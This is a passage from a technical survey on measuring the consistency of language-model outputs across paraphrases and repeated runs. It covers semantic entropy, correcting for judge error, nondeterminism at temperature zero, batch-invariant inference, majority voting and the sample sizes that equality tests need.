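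Kuhn and colleagues use the same shortcut on the grounds that sameness of meaning is transitive. True mutual entailment is transitive, but a classifier's verdicts may not be, because it can misjudge one pair and not another. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) counts mutual entailment among the rules that produce classes, while graded entailment produces only a network of links and embeddings produce only distances. That seems right in theory, but it seems to overrate mutual entailment in practice. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) allows for errors by treating each verdict as random, with one probability of a link between outputs that mean the same and another between outputs that don't, and then looks for groups in the resulting network. This helps with a judge's mistakes, but not with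 answers like A, B and C, whose meanings really do shade into one another.

### How a judge's errors change the agreement rate

Even if the meaning classes are clear, a judge's mistakes can distort an agreement rate. Let r be the true agreement rate, s the share of matching pairs that the judge accepts and t the share of non-matching pairs that it rejects. The measured rate m is then

m = s × r + (1 − t) × (1 − r)

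*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for the general problem of estimating a rate with an imperfect judge.

The judge in *Beyond Case Law* accepted 85% of the answers that people considered correct and 3.2% of those they considered incorrect. The table shows what would happen if a judge comparing pairs of outputs made mistakes at these rates. The lenient judge is hypothetical and accepts 98% of matching pairs and 20% of non-matching pairs.

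| True agreement | Measured by the strict judge | Measured by the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 59% |
| 80% | 69% | 82% |
| 95% | 81% | 94% |
| 100% | 85% | 98% |

With the strict judge, even a model whose answers always match would fail a requirement of 90% agreement.

We can correct for this by solving the formula for r:

r = (m + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with s and t estimated from examples labeled by people. But the labeled set has to be fairly large. With 72 matching pairs, an estimate of 85% for s has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the measured rate is 80.9%, the corrected rate is 95% when s is 85%, 91% when s is 89%, and almost 100% when s is 81%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is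 weak. If a judge is right 60% of the time on both kinds of pair, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one point in the measured rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

Judge errors affect the comparison of agreement with self-agreement less. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on all pairs, the constant part of the error cancels and the corrected difference is multiplied by s + t − 1, which is 0.82 for the strict judge, so two wordings with the same distribution still have a difference of zero. But the rates may differ. If one wording gets long replies and the other gets short ones, an entailment rule will judge more pairs to be different across the wordings than within them, and rewording will seem to change the answer when it only changes the length.

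### Semantic entropy

The best-known use of meaning classes is semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers to one prompt are spread over different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and a paper in *Nature* the next year, by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, made it widely known. It works as follows:

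1. Sample several outputs for the prompt. The *Nature* study used ten.
2. Group them into classes by mutual entailment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the outputs in each class. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, use the share of outputs in each class instead.
4. Compute −Σ p ln p over the classes, where p is the probability of a class.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three texts is 0.94. Putting the first two in the same class lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects how certain the model is.

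Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are false answers that vary with the random seed. They measure how often a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691. The method can't detect errors that a model makes every time.

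The matching rule also causes mistakes. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the rule put the answers in different classes and the method wrongly reported a confabulation.

Longer texts take more preparation to compare. To study biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then generated new answers and compared them. Regenerating each sentence wouldn't have worked, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their profession.

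Semantic entropy is computed for one prompt at a time, so it can't show whether two wordings get the same answer. If one wording always gets "Paris" and the other always gets "Madrid", both have an entropy of zero. Raj and colleagues avoid this by pooling answers to several paraphrases before computing the entropy, which is one version of what they call semantic consistency. Their other versions keep ParaRel's average over pairs but judge whether two answers mean the same thing instead of requiring them to be identical, so answers don't have to be sorted into classes.

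Researchers tested models on questions that invite common misconceptions. On one of the pairwise measures, an early GPT-3.5 model scored 82 out of 100 when they asked the same question at different temperatures and 54 when they paraphrased it. The models are old and the two tests used different sampling settings, but the gap suggests that both wording and chance affected the answers.

Semantic entropy is still a standard baseline in 2026, though it has many competitors. Liang and colleagues describe it as the foundation of methods that compare meanings, and in their tests it captured most of the information about correctness they could find in the meanings of sampled answers. For multiple-choice questions, *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) groups outputs by the chosen letter. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) clusters embeddings instead of using entailment.

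Other results are less favorable to semantic entropy. Ilia and Aziz compared seven measures of uncertainty on 12 combinations of models and question sets, and semantic entropy never ranked first when people graded the answers. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the ranking may differ for larger ones. Hoche and colleagues attribute semantic entropy's weakness to its matching rule. They trained an encoder to compare answers in light of the question, then used it in semantic entropy and three similar methods. The best of the four scored 0.76 on average, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method.

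### Confidence that depends only on meaning

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model's confidence in an answer should depend only on the meaning classes of the question and the answer. If we estimate confidence by the share of sampled outputs that give that answer, this requirement is distributional equality over meaning classes.

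Matta and colleagues tested it on 1,500 facts from ParaRel, with two wordings of each fact and 16 outputs per wording. The share of the most common answer differed between wordings by 0.163 on average. Some of this is chance, because even if the true share were 70% for both wordings, two samples of 16 would typically differ by about 0.13. But chance differences should shrink as samples grow, and in a further test of six models the average difference rose from 0.438 with four outputs to 0.508 with 16. They take this as evidence that the models are sensitive to wording.

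Their test is weaker than their definition, because it compares only the size of the largest class. A model that always named NBC for one wording and always named CBS for the other would pass. They also asked the model how confident it was. Its stated confidence differed by only 0.025 between wordings, mainly because it almost always reported near-certainty.

### Same answer, different format

Rewording a prompt can also change the form of the output, which affects any rule that expects a particular form. *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) introduces PARACONSIST, a benchmark of 900 prompts made up of 150 questions and five rewordings of each. Liu and Meng tested five small models at temperature zero. When a prompt asked for only a label or a single choice, the models often replied to the reworded versions in conversational prose. Only about 22% of these replies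 contained the correct label as a whole word, and Liu and Meng report that the other 78% fell outside the set of allowed answers. The 78% may include some replies with an allowed but incorrect label, since the two figures already add up to 100%.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured agreement on the answer separately from the format. They asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and to reply in JSON containing the category, a short supporting quotation and three key phrases. They ran the original prompt and three rewordings three times each at a temperature of 0.2.

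With one rewording of the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category as with the original for 94% of items. But the share of its outputs that contained readable JSON fell from 99% to 31%, and the share that met every requirement fell from 50% to 0.7%. Random variation between runs can't explain this. For 98% of items, three runs of the original prompt all gave the same category, and also for 98%, the three outputs were either all readable or all unreadable.

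Maiti and Chowdhury also report 16.4% "execution agreement" between the two prompts, defined as both outputs meeting all the requirements. This figure can't be right if only 0.7% of the outputs for one prompt met them all. It probably also counts pairs in which both outputs contained JSON but broke some other requirement.

Measured agreement depends heavily on the matching rule. Maiti and Chowdhury found 94% agreement when they accepted a category even if the JSON around it was broken. A program that read only valid JSON could find agreement on at most 31% of items. The lenient rule is appropriate if only the category matters, but the strict rule is better when the output goes to another program.

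### When the paraphrase changes the question

Maiti and Chowdhury meant their rewordings to preserve every instruction, but the published prompts suggest that two of them don't. The original prompt and the second rewording ask for the key phrases as a list, while the first and third rewordings ask only for three phrases. Qwen2.5-7B did badly on the first and third, and in the researchers' example of a failure, it left out the brackets that JSON requires around a list. The missing word "list" can't explain every failure, because Llama 3 did well on the third rewording and badly on the second. But some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be a response to a different request.

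The matching problem also applies to prompts, since a paraphrase may not ask the same question as the original. Faulty paraphrases cause false alarms in metamorphic testing that more sampling can't remove. If a tenth of the paraphrases in a test have a different correct answer, a model that is always right will score about 90%. Faulty paraphrases also affect tests of distributional equality, since answers to two different questions should have different distributions.

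One remedy is to filter the paraphrases. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022), Raj and colleagues generated paraphrases with three methods, trained a model to recognize genuine ones and kept the six it rated highest. In 2023, some of the same researchers said that these paraphrases weren't diverse enough and switched to prompting a language model with examples of four kinds of change, such as using synonyms or rearranging the sentence. A strict filter favors paraphrases that stay close to the original, which may be the least likely to reveal a problem.

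*State of What Art?*, which calls for testing models with many prompts, reports that its automatic paraphrases needed no manual checking. That may be true of its method and tasks, but the missing word "list" shows how easily people can overlook a change even in paraphrases they write themselves.

Repeated paraphrasing is riskier still, because each version may seem to ask the same thing as the one before while the last asks something different from the first. Exact distributional equality is transitive, so requiring it at every step also requires the same distribution of answers to the first and last questions.

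## Asking the same prompt twice: self-consistency and determinism

Repeating a prompt exactly shows how much a model's answers vary when neither the wording nor the meaning changes, whereas paraphrasing it may accidentally change the meaning. Many researchers call stability under repetition self-consistency, but others use the term for choosing an answer by vote or for stability under rewording.

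### Three meanings of self-consistency

In one sense, a model is self-consistent if it gives the same answer each time it is given the same prompt. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) use the term this way in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, where they estimate a model's confidence from how often its sampled answers to one prompt agree.

Self-consistency can also refer to a procedure rather than a requirement. In the decoding method of that name, which a team at Google introduced in 2022, the software samples several answers to one prompt and returns the most common one.

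The term can also mean that differently worded prompts get the same answer. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, avoid the ambiguity by calling variation between runs "randomness inconsistency" and variation between wordings "paraphrase inconsistency".

A model that always answers "yes" to one wording and always "no" to another gives the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated, but never the same answer to both wordings. A majority vote over repeated answers would not change this. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time to both wordings gives different answers in 42% of pairs, whether the two prompts are the same or different. A majority vote of five answers would give "yes" 84% of the time.

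Measures with different names can overlap. Ahn and Yin ran one prompt five times and counted the distinct answers, then did the same with five paraphrases. If the model samples its answers, the paraphrase count includes ordinary variation between runs, so only the excess over the single-prompt count can come from the wording.

Wu and colleagues compared these signals on six benchmarks with 16 models. Agreement between repeated runs predicted whether an answer was right slightly better than agreement across paraphrases. On arithmetic problems, the two scored 0.861 and 0.841, where guessing would score 0.5. The measure Wu and colleagues proposed scored 0.917. It compares 30 answers to the original prompt with 30 answers to versions that begin with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about tourists at a castle. This is close to a test of distributional equality, but it pools the answers from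 all the altered prompts, which can hide an effect if one added sentence makes "yes" more likely and another makes it less likely by the same amount.

### A prompt and its own answers

Repeated runs of a prompt draw from the same output distribution, so they always satisfy distributional equality, but their sampled answers can still differ. The probability that two sampled answers match, called the prompt's self-agreement, is 77% for the "RA Fisher" question.

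In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, ten times each. They called a model sure of its answer if it made the same choice at least nine times.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Questions it was sure of | Right when sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.3 | 59% | 53% | 81% |
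| | 0.7 | 52% | 25% | 93% |
| | 1.0 | 43% | 11% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.3 | 81% | 98% | 81% |
| | 0.7 | 81% | 96% | 82% |
| | 1.0 | 81% | 94% | 83% |

The smaller model's accuracy barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.6 percentage points, even though at temperature 1.0 it answered only one question in nine consistently. A stable total score therefore doesn't show that a model's individual answers are stable. The total is steady because it averages over many questions, each with fixed answer probabilities.

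The larger model is also old, so low self-agreement on simple multiple-choice questions is probably rare in current large models. Low self-agreement matters more for questions that call for judgment, such as the legal dispute that split 14 to 6.

Pinhanez and colleagues treat passing the nine-out-of-ten test as equivalent to a success rate of 99%, but a model that gives its usual answer only 90% of the time still passes in 74% of cases. Passing is also weak evidence of accuracy. At temperature 0.3, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters passed on 74% of the questions and was wrong on 45% of those.

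### Self-agreement as the baseline

When answers can be sorted into classes by meaning, the baseline for agreement between two wordings of a prompt is the average of their self-agreements. Open-ended replies need a similar baseline, which can be high.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used embeddings to measure the similarity between a model's replies to the same request. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while replies paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies to a request for a metaphor about time formed two clusters, a large one about rivers and a small one about weavers. Even with a sampling method designed to increase variety, at a temperature of 2.0, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

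Different models also gave similar replies to the same request, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. If one model's replies to two paraphrases have a similarity of 0.75, that is far above the score for random pairs, but two different models can score that high. Rewording made a measurable difference if the model's replies to each wording are 0.9 similar to one another, but not if they are also 0.75 similar.

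Studies of bias also need a comparison with edits that change only the wording, because changing a patient's gender in a prompt changes its wording too. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, it changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. Neither figure alone separates the effect of wording from chance, because the model might also change some answers if it received the same prompt again.

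A second experiment compared edits with both baselines. The researchers used 100 patient descriptions and three yes/no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They edited each description in four ways: swapping the gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases and adding colorful language. With two Llama 3.1 models, this made 24 combinations of edit, question and model. They tested each combination against sampling noise as follows:

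1. Sample ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the edited one, at temperature 0.7.
2. Measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of answers for each patient, and average it over the 100 patients.
3. Pool each patient's 20 answers, deal them at random into two groups of ten and compute the average again. Do this 10,000 times.
4. Conclude that the edit had an effect if the real average is larger than nearly all the reshuffled ones.

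The reshuffling shows how large the divergence would be if the edit made no difference. Whether an effect is significant depends on how noisy the model is. On one question, swapping the gender produced a divergence of about 0.02 in both models, but the effect was significant only for the larger model because its noise was less than half that of the smaller one.

Fourteen of the 24 combinations exceeded sampling noise. The researchers then compared the edits with paraphrases that changed a similar share of the tokens, and only two of the 14 exceeded this baseline. Both involved adding colorful language to prompts for the smaller model. Yang and colleagues warn that the two tests aren't equivalent. The noise test uses sampled answers, while the paraphrase test also uses next-token probabilities and is harder to pass, because the edit must change the answers more than a paraphrase does. It isn't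 clear how much of the drop from 14 to 2 comes from the baseline and how much from the change of test.

The paraphrase test can detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender reversed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. The results also depend on how much of the text the paraphrase changes. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

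A test of whether rewording a prompt changes the answer needs repeated runs of the same prompt as its baseline. Paraphrases can't be the baseline because the test is meant to measure their effect.

### When every prompt has one answer

If every prompt has a single fixed answer, self-agreement is 100%. Two wordings then either have the same answer, so their samples always match and their distributions are identical, or have different answers, so their samples never match and the total variation distance is 1. In this case, trace-pair agreement and distributional equality are equivalent, and the choice of coupling makes no difference. This may be why researchers who test with sampling off rarely say which requirement they mean.

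But turning sampling off changes the distributions, so the verdict may not hold for the model people use. The table shows this for two pairs of wordings, treating the answer as a single token. At temperature 1, the wordings in the first pair get "yes" 51% and 49% of the time, and those in the second get it 95% and 85% of the time.

| Temperature | 51% and 49%: distance | 51% and 49%: answers match | 95% and 85%: distance | 95% and 85%: answers match |
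|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.10 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 50% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 48% | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 100% |

At temperature 1, the wordings at 51% and 49% differ by 2 percentage points, while the wordings at 95% and 85% differ by 10. At temperature zero, the first pair always disagrees and the second always agrees, because choosing the likelier answer preserves only which side of 50% each probability is on.

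Yang and colleagues use the shift from 95% to 85% to explain why counting changed answers can miss real effects, and they found such an effect in two Qwen3 models. Changing a man's biography to a woman's made the models less inclined to choose "professor" over "nurse" as the person's profession, by about half a unit of log-odds, which would turn a 50% chance into 38%. But the models were nearly certain about most biographies, so the larger model's most likely answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, and few sampled answers would have changed either.

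Longer answers can be distorted even if the answers have exactly the same probabilities. Suppose the trampoline question gets these replies:

| Reply | Wording x | Wording y |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "He is covered." | 0 | 0.3 |
| "No." | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The model answers that John is covered with probability 0.6 under both wordings, so distributional equality holds for the final answer. But the most likely text is "Yes." for x and "No." for y. Greedy decoding also picks these replies, because "No" is the most likely first token for y. If the second reply were "Yes, he is covered." instead, greedy decoding would begin with "Yes", whose total probability would be 0.6, and give the same answer to both wordings. The result at temperature zero can therefore depend on how the model begins its sentences.

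These are cases of a more general problem that Clarkson and Schneider discuss as refinement. Programmers refine a specification by ruling out some of the behaviours it allows until it is concrete enough to run. A hyperproperty is sure to survive this only if it is subset-closed, meaning that if a set of runs satisfies it, so does every subset. The strict form of trace-pair agreement is subset-closed, but distributional equality isn't, for the same reason that the program printing 0, 1 or a secret bit became unsafe when only the secret bit was left. Clarkson and Schneider's result is about which runs are possible. Lowering the temperature also changes how likely the remaining runs are, so it can break distributional equality even before any output disappears.

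Two wordings stay distributionally equal at any temperature if they give every whole text exactly the same probability. They then also give every next token the same probability after any partial text, and temperature acts only on these next-token probabilities. At temperature zero, both wordings produce the same text unless two tokens are exactly tied. The wordings at 51% and 49% diverge when the temperature changes because their distributions were only close, and the trampoline replies diverge because only their final answers had equal distributions.

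### Temperature zero in practice

In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions but wrote the same text for only 37%. On college mathematics, it chose the same answer for 50% and never wrote the same text in all ten runs. Accuracy on some sets differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst runs.

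Agreement across all ten runs is a demanding standard, since a model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time would meet it for only about 60% of questions. The models are also old, but newer ones still vary. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Mistral Medium wrote between 42 and 50 different programs in 50 identical runs, while RNJ-1, a small model served through the program LM Studio, wrote one or two. Many such differences don't matter to the user. When the same study tested four frontier models, all the versions that a model wrote under the same conditions scored the same on the study's main measure of the code.

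Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. The most common appeared 78 times, so two of the 1,000 picked at random would be identical less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so a good matching rule would accept them as the same answer.

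The cause begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines showed that the routines that run a language model give exactly the same result whenever they receive exactly the same input. The common explanation, that the many parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is therefore not the main reason outputs vary.

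This variation usually comes from other users' requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the order in which its routines add numbers depends on the batch size. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still give one user's request different results in different batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control.

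These differences are tiny, and they change the chosen token only if the top two scores are nearly equal, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). Once one token differs, the texts soon diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests alone and then again on a busy server. The two outputs typically shared hundreds of tokens before the first difference and almost none after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem is worst for reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the chain of thought and the answer.

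*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested the effect of traffic on a server the researchers ran themselves, sending each of several prompts 20 times at temperature zero. When the calls ran one after another, each prompt got the same reply every time. With other traffic on the server, 4 of 12 test conditions produced more than one distinct reply.

Variation at temperature zero is therefore a poor guide to a model's uncertainty. The model probably assigned almost equal probability to "Queens" and "New York City", since otherwise rounding couldn't have changed the choice. Sampling would have picked each of them often, but the server's load produced a split of 992 to 8.

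Rounding also affects outputs above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities. A prompt's output distribution stays exactly the same between runs only if the server does the same computation each time. The shifts are small, but a tester who sends one wording in the morning and the other at a busy hour could mistake a change in load for an effect of the wording. Alternating between the wordings avoids this.

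### Getting the same output every time

One fix is to make the routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode. In one test, 50 trials of the same prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and always one in deterministic mode. SGLang can also reproduce its random choices, because it computes the Gumbel noise for each token from a user-supplied seed. The same prompt and seed then give the same text at any temperature.

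The slowdown can be worse on a shared server. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests running on SGLang. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way and then recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, so the order of additions is always the same. If a token differs, the software goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests never need this correction, and requests that don't require determinism skip the check.

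*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* looks at a different remedy, which is to train the model so that its top two scores are close less often.

All of these require control of the server or the model. Users of commercial services often can't even request a fixed output. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 205 models, of which 33 have no working temperature setting, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's recent models. Another 25 don't accept a seed. Even when a service accepts a seed, it may have no effect. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) repeated requests to a hosted model with the same seed at temperature 1.0. None of the four pairs of replies that could be compared matched, while all 34 pairs matched on servers the researchers controlled. The sample is small, and the hosted service may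 have ignored the seed.

A deterministic server gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, but two wordings of a question can still get opposite answers every time. A fixed seed hides variation without removing it, because users with different seeds still get different answers, in the same proportions as before.

### Majority voting

Voting makes answers more stable without fixing the random numbers. Suppose the software samples five answers to a Fisher question and returns the majority. For x, "yes" wins if it appears at least three times, which has probability

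0.870⁵ + 5 × 0.870⁴ × 0.130 + 10 × 0.870³ × 0.130² = 0.982

For y, the same calculation gives 0.999. The voted answers to the two wordings therefore agree 98% of the time, compared with 83% for single answers, and the total variation distance falls from 0.078 to 0.017. The model hasn't changed, and a single answer is still "yes" 87.0% of the time for x and 94.8% for y. Someone who tests a product that uses voting should test the voted answers, since users receive those, but a good result doesn't show that the underlying model is less sensitive to wording.

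Voting helps only if both wordings favor the same answer. For yes/no questions, the agreement probability can be written as

A = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

where p and q are the probabilities of "yes". A majority vote moves both probabilities away from ½. If they are on the same side of ½, the product is positive and grows, so agreement rises. If they are on opposite sides, it is negative and agreement falls.

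| Probability of "yes" for each wording | Single answers: match | Five votes: match | Single answers: distance | Five votes: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.0% and 94.8% | 83% | 98% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 51% and 60% | 50.2% | 50.7% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 45% and 60% | 49% | 47% | 0.15 | 0.28 |

In the second row, voting slightly improves agreement but nearly doubles the distance between the distributions.

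With more votes, the result gets closer to always choosing the likelier answer. With 10,001 votes, the wordings at 51% and 49% would get opposite answers about 96% of the time. But voting avoids the distortion in the trampoline example, because the software counts final answers instead of texts. "Yes." and "He is covered." count as votes for the same side, and with enough votes both wordings get "yes".

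Voting can't remove an effect of the wording itself. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, show why for numerical outputs, such as the movements of a robot arm. If the software averages K outputs, the expected squared error is

(average bias)² + (average variance) ÷ K

A prompt's bias is how far its average output is from the correct one, and its variance is how much its outputs scatter. Sampling the same prompt more times reduces only the variance. Using K different wordings replaces the bias of one prompt with the average bias of all K, which may be larger or smaller.

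The researchers tested this with OpenVLA, a language model adapted to control a robot, whose developers had trained it on only one instruction per task. In simulation, it succeeded 85.6% of the time with those instructions and 47.6% of the time with a paraphrase. They then sampled four actions for the paraphrase at each step and had the robot carry out the one closest to the others, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Combining the actions for three different paraphrases gave 53.2%, which was not significantly better than using one paraphrase.

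This is an extreme case, because the model had been trained on only one wording for each task, and one of the researchers judged that 32% of the paraphrases changed the task. Li and colleagues expect combining wordings to work better for ordinary language models, which have been trained on many wordings. For the robot, further training on paraphrased instructions did work, and a paraphrase then no longer lowered the success rate.

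## What each requirement costs to check

Someone testing a model from outside can usually only send prompts and read the replies, so the effort of a test depends mostly on how many replies it needs. The number needed to check trace-pair agreement stays the same however many different replies are possible. Checking distributional equality takes more replies as the number of possible replies grows, and with free text it takes too many to be feasible unless the tester can see the model's probabilities or compares only some features of the replies.

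### Counting matches

A tester checks agreement by sampling one output for each wording and deciding whether the two match. Each check is a single yes/no trial, however long the outputs are.

Suppose a tester samples 59 pairs of outputs, fresh each time, and every pair matches. If the agreement probability were 95% or lower, this would happen less than 5% of the time, because 0.95^59 is 0.048. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the agreement probability is above 95%. Reaching the same conclusion about 99% takes 299 matching pairs.

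A test that allows no mismatches needs few pairs, but it fails many good models. If the true agreement probability is 99%, all 59 pairs will match only 55% of the time. It is better to test more pairs and allow a few mismatches. A test of 181 pairs with at most four mismatches supports the same conclusion, and a model with 99% agreement passes it 96% of the time.

Estimating the agreement probability takes more pairs than checking it against a limit. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value, gives the number of pairs as

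ln(2/δ) ÷ (2t²)

where t is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 pairs, or 1,476 outputs. An error of at most 0.01 takes 18,445 pairs. The formula holds whatever the true rate is, so it is cautious. If the rate is near 95%, about 73 pairs will usually put the estimate within 0.05.

Comparing every output for x with every output for y makes the estimate more precise without generating more outputs, but the gain is very small for the Fisher questions. With 100 outputs for each question, this gives 10,000 pairs instead of 100. Each output appears in 100 of those pairs, so the results aren't independent, and the estimate is only as precise as one from about 119 fresh pairs. If a language model judges the matches, this method requires 9,900 extra judgments.

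A tester who checks the results after every pair and stops as soon as they look good will pass too many models. Sequential tests avoid this by fixing the stopping rule in advance. Wang and colleagues used one such test, the sequential probability ratio test, to check HyperPCTL* formulas. The tester chooses one agreement probability that is clearly good enough and another that is clearly too low. After each pair, the tester updates the ratio between the likelihoods of the results so far under these two probabilities, and stops when the ratio reaches a set limit.

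Suppose a match rate of 97% is good enough, 93% is too low, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. The test passes if the first 70 pairs all match and fails if four of the first 14 don't. On average it takes about 170 pairs if the true rate is 97% and about 130 if it is 93%, while a test with a fixed number of pairs needs about 300. The tester has to leave a gap between the two rates because a true rate exactly at the limit could keep any test undecided for as long as it ran. Wang and colleagues call this gap the indifference region.

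### Why samples can't confirm exact equality

Samples can provide strong evidence that two distributions differ. For the Fisher questions, the number of answers that each wording needs is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.870 × 0.130 + 0.948 × 0.052) ÷ 0.078² ≈ 210

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as its power. With only 20 answers per wording, the test would miss the difference more than 85% of the time.

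But a test that finds no difference doesn't show that there is none. If one wording gets "yes" 50% of the time and the other gets it 50.1% of the time, detecting the difference takes about 3.9 million answers per wording. If the gap is ten times smaller, it takes a hundred times as many. Some differences will be too small to detect however many answers a tester collects. Wang and colleagues therefore require probabilities in their security examples to be equal only within some ε.

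Once there is a tolerance, a tester can confirm that a difference lies inside it, usually with a pair of one-sided tests. One test assumes that the second wording gets "yes" at least 0.05 more often than the first, and the other assumes that it gets "yes" at least 0.05 less often. If the data reject both assumptions, the tester can conclude that the difference is smaller than 0.05. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method assumes a difference until the data rule it out, so a tester with too few answers will fail to confirm equality.

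If both wordings get "yes" 87% of the time, about 775 answers per wording give an 80% chance of confirming that the two rates are within 0.05 of each other. At 50%, where answers vary most, it takes about 1,700. It also takes more answers as the true difference approaches the 0.05 tolerance. With true rates of 87% and 90%, it takes about 3,100 per wording.

*GENIE* (2026), a paper on measuring the novelty of text, uses this method to check whether scores stay the same after paraphrasing. It sets the tolerance at a fifth of the standard deviation of the original scores and runs each one-sided test by resampling the data 10,000 times. For a yes/no question, the same rule would tolerate a difference of 0.067 if the original wording got "yes" 87% of the time and 0.10 if it got "yes" half the time, which seems generous. The method also compares only average scores. That is enough for yes/no answers,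 because the average determines the whole distribution, but essay grades could become much more scattered without changing the average.

### More possible answers, more samples

With more than two possible answers, the tester has more probabilities to compare. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, found the number of samples that a tester needs to tell whether two distributions over n possible outputs are equal or at least ε apart. Apart from a constant factor, it is

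max( n^(2/3) ÷ ε^(4/3), n^(1/2) ÷ ε² )

ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. The formula applies to the hardest pair of distributions, and the test only has to be right two-thirds of the time. Chan and colleagues proved that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The table gives results for a total variation distance of 0.05, so ε is 0.1. The last column is for the obvious alternative of estimating every probability under both wordings and comparing the estimates. All figures omit constant factors.

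| Possible outputs | Samples to test equality | Samples to estimate every probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| 10^2,500 (texts of 500 tokens) | 10^1,668 | 10^2,502 |

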